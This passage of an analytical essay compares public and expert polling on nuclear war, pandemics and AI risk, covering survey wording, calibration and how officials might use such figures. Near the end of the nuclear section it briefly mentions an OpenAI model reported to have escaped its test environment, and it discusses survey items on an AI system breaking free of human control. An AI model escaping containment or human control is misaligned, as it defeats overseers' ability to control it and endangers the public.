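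A long series of polls also provides a record of failed predictions. In March 1951 three quarters of Americans expected a world war by 1956, and none came. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance is not necessarily wrong if it doesn't happen, and most of Gallup's early polls covered overlapping years, so they amount to only one or two separate tests. Still, majorities expected a world war in most polls of the early 1950s and again in 1961. The first AI polls with a ten-year horizon date from 2023, so nobody can fully check them until 2033.

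Older survey questions about "world war" are useful evidence on nuclear fear, even though a world war would not necessarily be nuclear. Kramer, Kalick and Milburn compiled decades of nuclear polling in 1983. Fiske cites their finding that, since 1946, between 63% and 79% of Americans had believed that any major war would be nuclear. If the lowest of these figures applied in March 1951, at least 39% of Americans expected a nuclear war within five years.

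### The missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may have produced the greatest fear of war in the period, but there are no national figures to confirm it. Gallup questioned 553 people within hours of President Kennedy's announcement of a blockade of Cuba, but Smith could not find even a copy of the questionnaire.

The best evidence on the Cuban missile crisis comes from two small communities in Illinois. NORC interviewed 1,126 people there in March 1962 for another study and reinterviewed 547 of them between 27 October and 4 November. In March, just over a quarter had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week. During the crisis, 65% had. Yet only 38% expected a war within the next few years, and 45% said the Cuban situation had made war with Russia less likely, while 28% said more likely. About 4% had done anything for their own safety or survival.

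These results probably understate the fear at its worst. The two governments reached a settlement on 28 October, the day after the interviews began, so most people answered after learning that the crisis had ended peacefully. Many Americans remember the week as terrifying, and some University of Michigan students described feeling numb and helpless, but students and people with vivid memories don't represent the whole country. The Illinois residents didn't either, though NORC could compare their answers with what the same people had said before the crisis.

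The outcome seems to have reassured the public. By April 1963, the share expecting a world war within five years was less than half what it had been in September 1961, and the 58% who did not expect one was the highest in the series. Concern about Cuba also faded. Cuba accounted for 31% of mentions when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem in November 1962, but only 3% of people named it in September 1963. The figure had been under 2% in August 1962, so a series starting then would have shown almost no change over the year, rather than the steep fall seen from November.

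Pollsters also tend to ask about nuclear war when it is in the news. Fiske notes that the number of surveys rose after events such as the first Soviet atomic test and the Cuban missile crisis. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* traces a decline in public engagement with nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1980. Polls are therefore most frequent in the years when people were most likely to be alarmed, so an average of all published results would overstate the usual level of fear.

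Some nuclear events barely affected opinion. Moore, in *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*, reported on a Gallup poll taken after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Americans were about as likely as they had been a decade earlier to think the United States might become involved in a nuclear war. But most thought other countries would probably use nuclear weapons within ten years.

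### Ladders, worry and survival

A yes-or-no question can't show whether a person thinks war is barely likely or nearly certain. By the early 1980s Gallup was also asking people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a numerical ladder. At the end of 1983, 52% of respondents put the chance at 50% or higher, and by 1989 29% did, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Some people may have chosen the middle of the ladder to mean "I don't know", but that is unlikely to explain a 23-point fall while relations between the superpowers were improving.

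Surveys differed in whether they explained the middle of the scale. In a 1963 civil defence survey, NORC's interviewers had people sort cards into pockets numbered 0 to 10 and explained that five meant the chances were "about fifty-fifty". The General Social Survey's *landwar* question used a scale from 1 to 7 for the likelihood of "an all-out atomic war" in the next ten years. The interviewer explained only the two ends, so someone who chose 4 could have meant an even chance or something between the two ends.

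The General Social Survey, a study of American households, has also asked since the mid-1970s whether people expect the country "to fight in another world war in the next 10 years". In 2018 the answers split evenly, according to Demo Memo's *Will the U.S. Go to War?* (2019). Because half of respondents expected a world war even in an ordinary year, a similar result during a crisis may not be evidence that the crisis made people more afraid.

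Worry doesn't always vary with age as it does in American polls about AI. In *Extent of worry*, a 1983 Japanese survey of 2,173 people, 34% said they worried "very much" about war. The share was 17% among people in their twenties and 49% among those in their sixties, who had lived through the Second World War as adults. The question didn't specify a war, so older respondents may have been thinking of that one.

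Questions about personal survival measure how bad people expect a war to be. Fiske reports that about 40% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military would protect the country completely or prevent heavy damage. People's estimates of how likely a war was did not rise to match over those 30 years. A question on overall concern would have combined beliefs about severity and likelihood and hidden the change.

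Some of these beliefs rested on mistakes. In June 1964, 66% of Americans thought the United States already had anti-missile missiles ready to use. Graham found that about three quarters of the public wrongly believed the country had a fairly effective defence against nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with 70% rating their own chances of survival as poor, unless many people thought the country could defend itself but they would die anyway.

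### Fear and action

Most people who feared nuclear war did nothing about it. Fiske's review found that the typical American did not write to a politician, sign a petition or give money to an antinuclear group. The television film *The Day After* made people more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and led some to contact antinuclear groups, mainly for information, but it did not lead to a flood of letters or calls to the government.

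A 1983 study by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw helps explain why people who worry about nuclear war do not always become activists. It compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who prepare for a war by building shelters or storing food. Respondents in its Chicago sample put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one half. The table combines the study's findings with those of the other studies Fiske reviewed.

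| Group | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Could they survive it? | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Higher than average in some studies |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Low, though they think war fairly likely |
| Most people | They doubt their actions would matter | No | Seldom |

Activists and survivalists both act, but in ways that match what they think can be changed. Worry alone would have been a poor predictor of what either group did. Survivalists, for example, report little worry but still dig shelters. Believing that an action will work seems to matter more. One study also found that people who thought a war would be both likely and severe were more inclined to become involved.

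Several studies linked activism to a belief that citizens can make a difference, but most were small, one-time surveys of a single city or of college students.

Fear of nuclear war may also have changed private behaviour. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to save money. People have less reason to save if they doubt there will be a future. But people with low incomes or a gloomy outlook might both save less and expect more disasters, so this correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

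Supporting a policy also takes less effort than acting on it. Gallup found in 1960 that 72% of Americans favoured a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters. In January 1963, weeks after the missile crisis, 2% chose fallout shelters as the most important of eight issues and 41% chose them as the least important.

In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), Fiske warns psychologists against assuming that nuclear war should be different from other political issues, and against overestimating how many people share their views. Most people rarely do anything political beyond voting, so denial isn't needed to explain their inaction on nuclear war. The same caution applies to AI surveys, many of which come from organisations that already consider the risk urgent.

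### Ukraine, Iran and a third world war

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, led pollsters to ask nuclear questions again. AP-NORC (2026) repeated a question about Ukraine just before the Iran war, and YouGov polled as that war began. Emerson College Polling asked about a world war in March 2025 and March 2026 (*55% of Voters Expect World War Within the Next Four Years*; *Democrats Maintain Midterm Advantage*, 2026).

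| Poll | What respondents judged | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | US likely to get into a nuclear war within 10 years | 46%, October–November 2025 | 34%, February 2022 |
| AP-NORC | War in Ukraine has raised the possibility of nuclear weapons use | 49%, February 2026 | 71%, March 2022 |
| YouGov | Greater chance of a world war than five years ago | 54%, 27 February–2 March 2026 | 46%, 4 January 2026 |
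| Emerson College Polling | World war likely within four years | 63%, 16–17 March 2026 | 55%, March 2025 |

The first two rows measure different things, so their apparently opposite trends don't necessarily conflict. A person can think the Ukraine war no longer adds much to the danger and still expect a nuclear war for other reasons. AP-NORC also changed its wording, from Russia's invasion to the war between Russia and Ukraine, which may have made Russia's threats less prominent, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 22-point fall.

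The 8-point rise in YouGov's polls is larger than chance would normally produce, and it is the best evidence in the table that the war raised fears, because YouGov recorded the earlier figure of 46% for a world war eight weeks before the attack on Iran. Emerson's polls also show a rise of 8 points, but the company surveyed registered voters in 2025 and likely voters in 2026, and drew them from different online panels. Some of the increase may also have come before the war. *Western countries see World War III coming* (Ross, 2026) reported two weeks before the attack that the share of people predicting a world war had risen sharply since March 2025.

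Ross wrote that Americans, Canadians, Britons and the French thought a world war was more likely than not within five years. The Root's *Are We Actually Headed Toward World War 3?* reported that the same Politico poll found at least one in three people in those countries held that view. Both can be right if more people called a war likely than unlikely but many had no opinion. The two descriptions might still give readers different impressions of whether most people expected a war.

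YouGov's comparison with five years ago will also become harder to interpret. In early 2026 the baseline was early 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. In early 2028 it will be early 2023, a year into the war, so fewer people may say that the chance of nuclear war has grown even if they are just as afraid. The American National Election Studies item *VAR CF0825 Chances of Country in Bigger War* has a similar problem, with a less precise baseline of "a few years ago".

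In the autumn of 2025, 65% of Americans were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, down from 69% in March 2022. A similar share, 66%, told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, a far worse event. Only 37% had considered what they would do in a nuclear attack. As the Iran war began, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought the chance of a world war had grown.

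*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey, published by Statista in February 2024, in which 67% of Americans thought a nuclear war likely within ten years. YouGov's figures were 34% in 2022 and 46% in 2025. Together, these figures would mean that expectations doubled in two years and then lost most of the gain. Differences in samples or answer options more plausibly explain at least part of this swing, which is a reason not to combine figures from different publishers into one trend.

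### Public, expert and superforecaster estimates

For the same study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on two surveys.

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median converted to 10 years |
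|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 4.9% |
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.5% |

The last column assumes a constant hazard over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045. On that assumption, even a member of the public at the 75th percentile, who answered 35%, would put the ten-year chance at about 19%. Yet 46% of Americans told YouGov that a nuclear war within ten years was likely. The two questions cover different events, since a nuclear war could kill far fewer than 10 million people, but many of those who chose "likely" must have meant a chance well below 50%.

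The public sample consisted of people who had taken part in earlier studies by the institute, which had recruited them through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in subjects such as world news. They may have thought about nuclear war more than most people. The institute's earlier work on extinction suggests that their 10% estimate might also have been far lower if they had answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events.

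The public is not always more pessimistic than specialists. Its median estimate for nuclear catastrophe was twice the experts', but its first estimate for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament was slightly below the AI experts'. Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates for both risks. Neither event has happened, so the results don't show which group is right.

Williams and colleagues also converted earlier expert estimates into a risk per year. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. Their five-year median of 10% compounds to 19% over ten years, so the two answers were almost perfectly consistent. In the 2022 tournament, 12 nuclear experts gave a 3.4% chance of a nuclear conflict killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.12% a year. The 2024 experts gave a 5% chance of an event between these two in size, with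 10 million deaths, which works out at 0.24% a year. The estimates fall as the disaster gets larger, as they should, although the panels, dates and political circumstances were different.

### Nuclear survey practices for AI

AI pollsters could adopt several of these practices. Specifying a time frame, such as Gallup's five years, would keep respondents from assuming their own. Pollsters could ask separately how likely a disaster is and whether citizens can prevent it, since the nuclear research links belief in prevention to activism. They could also interview a panel before the next AI incident and return to the same people within days of it, as NORC happened to do in Illinois. Ipsos (2026) covers fears of both AI and major-power conflict, and repeating both questions in the same survey would show whether a rise in concern about AI is part of a general rise in anxiety.

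Williams and colleagues' conditional questions would also work in AI surveys. The median expert gave a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030 and thought this would raise the risk of a catastrophe by half. An expert who held both views and put the overall risk at 5% would have to put it at 7.5% if Iran gets the weapons and about 4.2% if it does not, so that the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 5%. An AI survey could ask how people's estimates would change if an AI system escaped its developer's control and caused deaths. It would need to check that each person's answers are consistent, since 50 of the 151 participants in the nuclear survey gave at least one forecast that contradicted their others.

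About 15% of the nuclear participants said an accidental detonation would lower their estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe, because it might shock governments into acting. A contained AI accident could have the same effect on some people, so a fall in concern afterwards would not necessarily mean they had stopped taking the danger seriously.

Other practices depend on what people know about the threat. Americans could judge their chances of surviving a nuclear war because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima. An equivalent question about AI would have to describe a particular disaster, and YouGov's results for different causes of extinction show that the description could change how worried people say they are. Nuclear weapons also have known owners, so surveys can track the perceived threat from each country. *Trends in Nuclear Security Assessments* (2022) used ratings from 0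 to 10 and found that the public saw less danger from Russia in 2001 and 2003 than in the late 1990s, but more danger from China in 2003 than in 2001. With AI, people disagree about whether to fear the users or the systems themselves.

The clearest advantage of the nuclear polls is that nearly everyone noticed the same crises. In September 1962, a month before the missile crisis, 94% of Americans had heard or read about the country's troubles with Cuba. Most participants in the August 2026 focus groups had not heard about the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. Polls can't show how the public responds to an event most people missed. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) reviewed more than 500 surveys and concluded that public views on arms control changed mainly in response to real events reported in the media, not because experts' views spread to the public. If the same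 is true of AI, the first widely reported accident may change poll results more than researchers' warnings do.

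## Pandemic surveys that can be checked against events

Most Americans expected a world war in the early 1950s and were wrong, but one failed prediction is weak evidence of how well people judge risks. Pandemics give researchers far more predictions to check. They recur, with influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 before COVID-19, and in each one every person either catches the disease or doesn't. A survey that asks 5,000 people about their own risk therefore collects 5,000 forecasts, which researchers can compare with infection and death rates a few months later.

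Researchers can then measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If ten people each give themselves a 20% chance of infection and are well calibrated as a group, about two of them will catch the disease. The mean stated probability, not the median, should therefore equal the share who become infected.

### Estimates from March 2020

The Understanding America Study is a panel that the University of Southern California recruits by mailing invitations to random US addresses, lending a computer or tablet to people who need one. Between 10 and 31 March 2020, 6,684 members who had not been diagnosed with COVID-19 answered a survey about it. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100%, the chance that "you will get the coronavirus in the next three months", and then the chance of dying from it if infected. *Relationships Between Initial COVID-19 Risk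 Perceptions and Protective Health Behaviors* (Bruine de Bruin and Bennett, 2020) reports medians of 10% for infection and 5% for death if infected, and means of 21% and 15%.

In late June, the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 5% to 8% of Americans had caught the virus, most of them without a positive test. The median survey answer was close to this estimate, but the mean was about three times as high. Lockdowns probably kept infections down, so some of the high answers may have been sensible forecasts for a country that took fewer precautions.

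Respondents overestimated the danger of dying by much more. Most later estimates put the share of infected Americans who died in 2020 between 0.5% and 1%. Part of the error is understandable, because news reports in March usually gave the case fatality rate, which divides deaths by confirmed cases and so misses untested mild infections. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, a survey of German students, cites estimates of that rate between 1.36% and 3.17%. The median American answer was above that range.

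Multiplying the two answers gives a person's overall chance of dying from COVID-19 within three months. For someone who gave both medians, it is 0.5%. The average across all respondents is higher, because people who thought infection likely also tended to think it deadly. It can be calculated from the means, the standard deviations and the correlation of 0.21 between the answers:

0.2125 × 0.1517 + 0.21 × 0.2290 × 0.2245 ≈ 4.3%.

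That would mean about 11 million deaths among US adults by the end of June, when the country had recorded about 125,000. The answers to the two questions together imply a toll about 90 times too high, although nobody in the survey predicted 11 million deaths and probably few respondents multiplied their answers.

### Death tolls that people forecast too low

Surveys that asked for the number of deaths produced errors in the opposite direction. In early 2020, *Use of Rapid Online Surveys to Assess People's Perceptions* asked Americans and Britons how many people in their country would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year.

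| Estimate | Answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Own infection within three months, US | Median 10%, mean 21% | 5–8% |
| Own death if infected, US | Median 5%, mean 15% | About 0.5–1% |
| US deaths in 2020 | 61% expected 500 or fewer | About 350,000 |
| UK deaths in 2020 | 72% expected 500 or fewer | About 75,000 |
| German deaths in 2020, students | Median 3,000 | More than 30,000 |

Timing explains some of the contrast. At the time of the American and British survey, the typical American participant thought only 100 people in the country had the virus. But the German students answered after restrictions had begun, and their median estimate was still about a tenth of the actual death toll. Their estimates ranged from 100 deaths to 2.4 million.

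The answer format probably also contributed. On a percentage scale, someone who wants to say a risk is small may type 1%, which would be about 2.6 million American adults. Asked for a number of deaths, the same person may think 500 is small. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute replaced percentages with odds and examples, but there was no outcome to show which answers were more accurate. COVID-19 estimates can be compared with what happened, and people overestimated the risk when answering in percentages and underestimated it when answering in numbers of deaths. Surveys can therefore support either the claim that the public overestimated COVID-19 or the claim that it underestimated it.

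Experts also forecast too few deaths. The British study *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* collected forecasts in April 2020 and scored them in January 2021. Experts were more accurate than laypeople, even those who scored high on a numeracy test, but they still underestimated the pandemic. They also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. On average, only 1.8 out of four ranges contained it, when three should have.

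To score these forecasts, the researchers could take deaths from official records, but nobody had counted infections. They estimated infections by dividing deaths by an estimate of the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. With 75,000 deaths, a rate of 1% implies 7.5 million infections and a rate of 0.5% implies 15 million. A forecast of 10 million could therefore look too high or too low, depending on which rate the researchers used.

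### Who misjudged their own risk

In the Understanding America Study, people aged 65 and older put their chance of dying if infected at 23% on average, compared with 13% for younger people. The real risk also rose with age, but far more steeply, and was over a hundred times as high for people in their seventies as for people in their twenties. Younger respondents therefore overestimated their risk by a larger factor than older respondents did.

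Some groups at higher risk of infection also gave lower estimates of their chances. Black respondents gave an average of 15% and white respondents 22%, although Black Americans caught the virus at higher rates that spring. People with below-median incomes averaged 19% and richer people 24%, although many in the lower-income group couldn't do their jobs from home. Respondents in the five states that the researchers classed as worst hit averaged only one percentage point higher.

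Researchers can also find errors without waiting for an outcome. A representative group should have the same average risk as the country, so if most of its members rate their own risk below average, they must be too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about others. *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour* (Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern among 1,591 people in the United States during the first week of the pandemic. Participants became more aware of the danger over the week but underestimated their own risk of infection relative to the average person's. This is compatible with the high estimates in the Understanding America Study, since someone can overestimate both risks and still think their own is smaller.

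It is less clear whether experience corrects such beliefs. *Beliefs and Risk Perceptions About COVID-19* compared representative French surveys taken about two weeks into the spring 2020 lockdown and about two weeks before it ended. Perceived risks were high in the first survey and higher in the second, and personal experience with COVID-19 had no detectable effect on beliefs. In Hong Kong, however, the share of respondents who considered the disease serious fell from 97% to 77% over five survey rounds, and perceived chances of cure and survival more than tripled, according to *Psychobehavioral Responses and Likelihood of Receiving COVID-19 Vaccines during the Pandemic*. The Hong Kong respondents were mostly young, female and well educated, so the trend may not hold for the whole city.

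The Hong Kong surveys also show how much an answer can depend on what the respondent assumes others will do. Between 87% and 93% of respondents thought they would probably catch COVID-19 if nobody took precautions, but between 19% and 42% thought so under the conditions at the time. These results are compatible because they concern different scenarios, but many polls don't specify which scenario respondents should assume.

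### Perceived risk and precautions

Bruine de Bruin and Bennett also asked what people had done in the past seven days to protect themselves. Ninety percent had washed their hands or used sanitiser several times a day, 57% had avoided crowds and public spaces, and 37% had cancelled or postponed air travel. The researchers divided respondents into four groups of similar size by perceived risk. In the group that thought infection least likely, 83% reported handwashing and 45% avoided crowds, compared with 94% and 67% in the group that thought it most likely.

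After adjustment for age, income and other traits, the odds of handwashing rose by a factor of 1.45 from one group to the next. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that people were 45% more likely to wash their hands. An increase from 83% to 94% over three steps raises the odds from about 5 to about 16, which is nearly the same factor per step. The perceived chance of dying if infected had no clear link with handwashing, and its link with avoiding crowds was weaker than that of infection risk.

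Events mattered more than these differences in belief. Half of the respondents answered before 13 March, when the White House declared a national emergency and several states announced school closures. In that half, 43% avoided crowds, compared with 71% of those who answered later. The median estimate of infection risk rose from 5% to 10%, while the estimated risk of death if infected stayed at 5%. People chose when to respond, so the two halves may have differed in other ways, but the gap remained after the statistical adjustments.

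The survey can't show that people took precautions because they believed the risk was greater. A frightening news report could have changed both their beliefs and their behavior, or people could have reported handwashing they hadn't done. Staying at home may also lead people to lower their estimate of their own infection risk, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

Jesper Akesson and colleagues avoided some of these problems by changing people's beliefs in an online experiment in 2020. The 3,610 participants, in the United States and Britain, greatly overestimated how infectious COVID-19 was, and expert estimates partly corrected them. But participants who thought the virus more infectious were less willing to take precautions, so correcting the overestimate could make people more careful. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a study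 of attitudes to China's COVID-19 policies, describes this finding as fatalism, the belief that infection and death are hard to avoid. It also cites an American experiment by Hayes and Clerk in which fatalistic people were less inclined to support protective measures.

Fatalism can be reasonable, given what a person believes. In an invented example, Carla meets 20 people a week and could cut this to ten. If each meeting carries a 5% chance of infection, the cut lowers her weekly risk from 64% to 40%. If she thinks each meeting carries a 50% chance, she would put her risk above 99% either way, so meeting fewer people seems pointless.

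The experiment and the March survey do not necessarily conflict. Beliefs about how infectious the virus is differ from beliefs about one's own chance of infection. Most survey respondents gave themselves a fairly low chance, so they had something to gain from precautions. Even the group that thought infection most likely, with answers from 39% to 100%, took more precautions than the others, though some people in it may have given up. Akesson and colleagues also measured willingness to act, which may differ from what participants later did.

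### Did COVID-19 make people expect another pandemic?

The polling company Ipsos has asked people in many countries each year how real they consider the threat of various events in the next 12 months, including a major health epidemic breaking out in their country. The table shows the share who called the epidemic threat very or somewhat real.

| Year | Epidemic a real threat |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 49% |
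| 2019 | 51% |
| 2020 | 78% |
| 2022 | 60% |
| 2023 | 63% |
| 2024 | 62% |
| 2025 | 60% |

The 2018 figure comes from Statista, and the 2020 figure from Ipsos' *Concern over Health Epidemic (78%, +27 Points) Overtakes Hacking (74%)* (2020), a survey of 28 countries. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Ipsos (2023), and the next from Ipsos (2024). The list of countries changed between years, but Ipsos (2025) finds the same pattern in 20 countries that took part throughout, with 51% in 2019, 79% in 2020 and about 60% in 2025.

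COVID-19 therefore seems to have raised expectations by about 28 points at first and by about 9 points in the longer run. A general rise in pessimism is a less likely explanation, because the share who saw hacking as a real threat fell by one point in 2020 and was only about two points higher in 2025 than in 2019. Nearly everyone lived through the pandemic, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and some of the remaining 9 points could have another cause.

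Whether people should have changed their minds after COVID-19 depends on what they knew before. Four influenza pandemics in the century before COVID-19 imply a rate of about 4% a year, and adding COVID-19 raises it to about 5%. People who knew this history had little reason to revise their estimates, while those who had thought of pandemics as a thing of the past had reason to raise theirs. People can also wrongly conclude that a rare event won't happen again soon. The hydrologist Gabriel Katul, quoted in The Independent, warned that a "100-year flood" can come again the next year.

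In 2020, 22% of respondents did not call a major epidemic a real threat, even though one was under way. In Sweden the share was 37%. Some respondents probably thought the question meant a new epidemic, or didn't consider the current one a serious danger. The 78% who did call an epidemic a real threat could therefore include both people who feared a new disease and people who were thinking of the existing one.

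More recent American polls cover longer periods. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 70% thought a widespread US outbreak of a new infectious disease was somewhat or very likely within ten years, and 49% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans called it very likely. Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025) reports that in a February 2025 survey of 5,876 adults, 58% were worried about another global pandemic in their lifetime, the same share as a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Spread of infectious diseases as a threat* (2025) reports views of the present instead, with a median of 60% across 25 countries calling the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to their country. Pew also found that concern about infectious diseases had declined.

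People's expectation of a pandemic is separate from their confidence that the government could cope with one. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found in July 2026 that four in ten adults thought the country was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020. Much of the public had no opinion yet on the government's response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### My risk, my country's risk and humanity's risk

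These polls cover events of very different sizes. COVID-19 killed perhaps 20 million people, about 0.25% of humanity. A global catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, the usual threshold, would be about 40 times as deadly, and extinction about 400 times.

| Who is at risk | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | Catching COVID-19 within three months | Median chance of 10%, March 2020 |
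| The respondent's country | New infectious disease spreads widely within ten years | 70% likely, 2025 |
| The world | Another global pandemic in the respondent's lifetime | 58% worried, 2025 |
| All of humanity | A pandemic ends the human race | 53% concerned, April 2023 |

The last two results are only 5 points apart, although one event is likely to happen and the other is human extinction. Researchers at Duke University put the chance of a pandemic similar to COVID-19 at about 2% in any year, according to The Independent. At that rate, a person has a 55% chance of seeing at least one over 40 years.

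Forecasters give much lower figures for the largest disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%, and the median specialist in biological risk put it at 3%. For extinction, the medians were 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among specialists. Superforecasters therefore considered a catastrophe about 80 times as likely as extinction, and specialists considered it three times as likely. Poll respondents asked about "a devastating pandemic" could have either outcome in mind.

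A person's own risk can also differ from the risk to the country as a whole. A healthy 25-year-old in March 2020 could reasonably expect hundreds of thousands of deaths nationally and still put their own chance of dying from COVID-19 below one in a thousand. With extinction, the two risks can't differ, because an event that kills everyone also kills the respondent.

### What can be checked about AI

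The same 2025 Ipsos survey asked about an AI-based defence system that breaks free of human control and threatens humanity. Across 30 countries, 62% called this a real threat in the next 12 months, and 60% said the same of a major epidemic in their own country. Epidemics have happened many times but there is no record of a runaway defence system, so the similar results are a reason to doubt that people use "real threat" as a measure of probability. Only the epidemic figure can be checked against how often such events have happened.

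Accuracy on one survey question does not guarantee accuracy on another. The Understanding America Study asked two consecutive questions about the same disease, using the same scale. The median respondent's answer was close on the chance of infection but at least five times too high on the chance of dying. Extinction from AI is much further from anything people have experienced, and nobody could check the forecasts if it happened.

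Researchers could still test how people use probability scales by asking about smaller AI risks, such as the respondent's chance of losing a job to AI or losing money to a voice-cloning scam within a year. Interviewing the same people a year later would show who tends to overstate small chances. That could help separate people who use 5% to mean "small" from those who mean one in 20, though it would not show whether a 5% estimate of extinction is too high.

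Another test is whether a person's answers are consistent. Williams, writing about the 2022 tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median college graduate in its public survey expected human extinction in 2500 and 9 billion births from 2023 onwards. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, there would be 9 billion births by about 2092. Falling birth rates would delay this, but even a scenario with much lower fertility than today's has at least 10 billion births by 2200. Since these are group medians, a proper test would compare each respondent's own answers.

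One reader of these results suggested that respondents imagined an extinction scenario and gave its date without considering how likely it was. If so, the year 2500 is not a forecast in the usual sense. Explanations from respondents would have helped to settle this, but the public survey didn't collect any.

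## How officials should read the figures

An official who hears that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI and human survival could treat the figure as evidence of how dangerous AI is, how worried people are, or which policies they would accept. Polls are poor evidence of the danger but better evidence of worry, especially when pollsters repeat the same question. They can also inform policy if the question mentions what a policy would cost.

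### Why public estimates do not measure the danger

Officials can learn something new about the world from a survey if respondents know things that officials don't. People know whether they have lost a job or caught a disease, but hardly anyone has private information about whether an AI system could kill everybody.

Averaging many answers doesn't remove an error that all respondents share. Suppose each answer combines the true risk, this shared error and the respondent's own error. Averaging 1,000 answers shrinks the typical effect of the individual errors about 32-fold (√1,000) but leaves the shared error unchanged. The shared error can be huge. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked the question.

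The public also did badly on questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The college graduates in the public survey scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

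Officials may also count the same evidence twice. Quinnipiac published its 73% figure after weeks of warnings from AI researchers and executives. If those warnings made people more concerned, the poll partly measures how far the warnings spread and does not make them more credible.

Concern still matters whatever the true size of the risk, because worried people want explanations from someone they trust. In the same Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An official could reasonably conclude that reassurance from those companies won't calm many people.

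### The case against using experts' probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI either. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no base rate. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to use personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even after months of debate in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

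Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can establish a good track record for forecasting tiny probabilities, which might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster who gives no explanation. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

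These numbers depend on how the test is set up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every event had a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Researchers could probably write that many about accidents and illnesses, so they could detect a habit of overestimating small risks. But someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning may not be good at estimating deaths from AI. The lack of comparable events is therefore a stronger objection than the number of questions needed.

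Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. They add that scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to report the high end of a range. This last point is less convincing, because someone who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible should answer about 0.5%, which is the probability of the event given what they know.

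Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development that depend on estimates of catastrophic risk, on grounds of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government should be able to justify restrictions to people who disagree with them, and that it can't do so with a number the forecaster can't explain. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply aggregate researchers' guesses.

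### The case for putting numbers on the risk

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris that people in congressional hearings assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. Published estimates let them say whether they are more or less concerned than a particular group, and why. Economists have collected forecasts of inflation and growth for a similar purpose since the 1960s.

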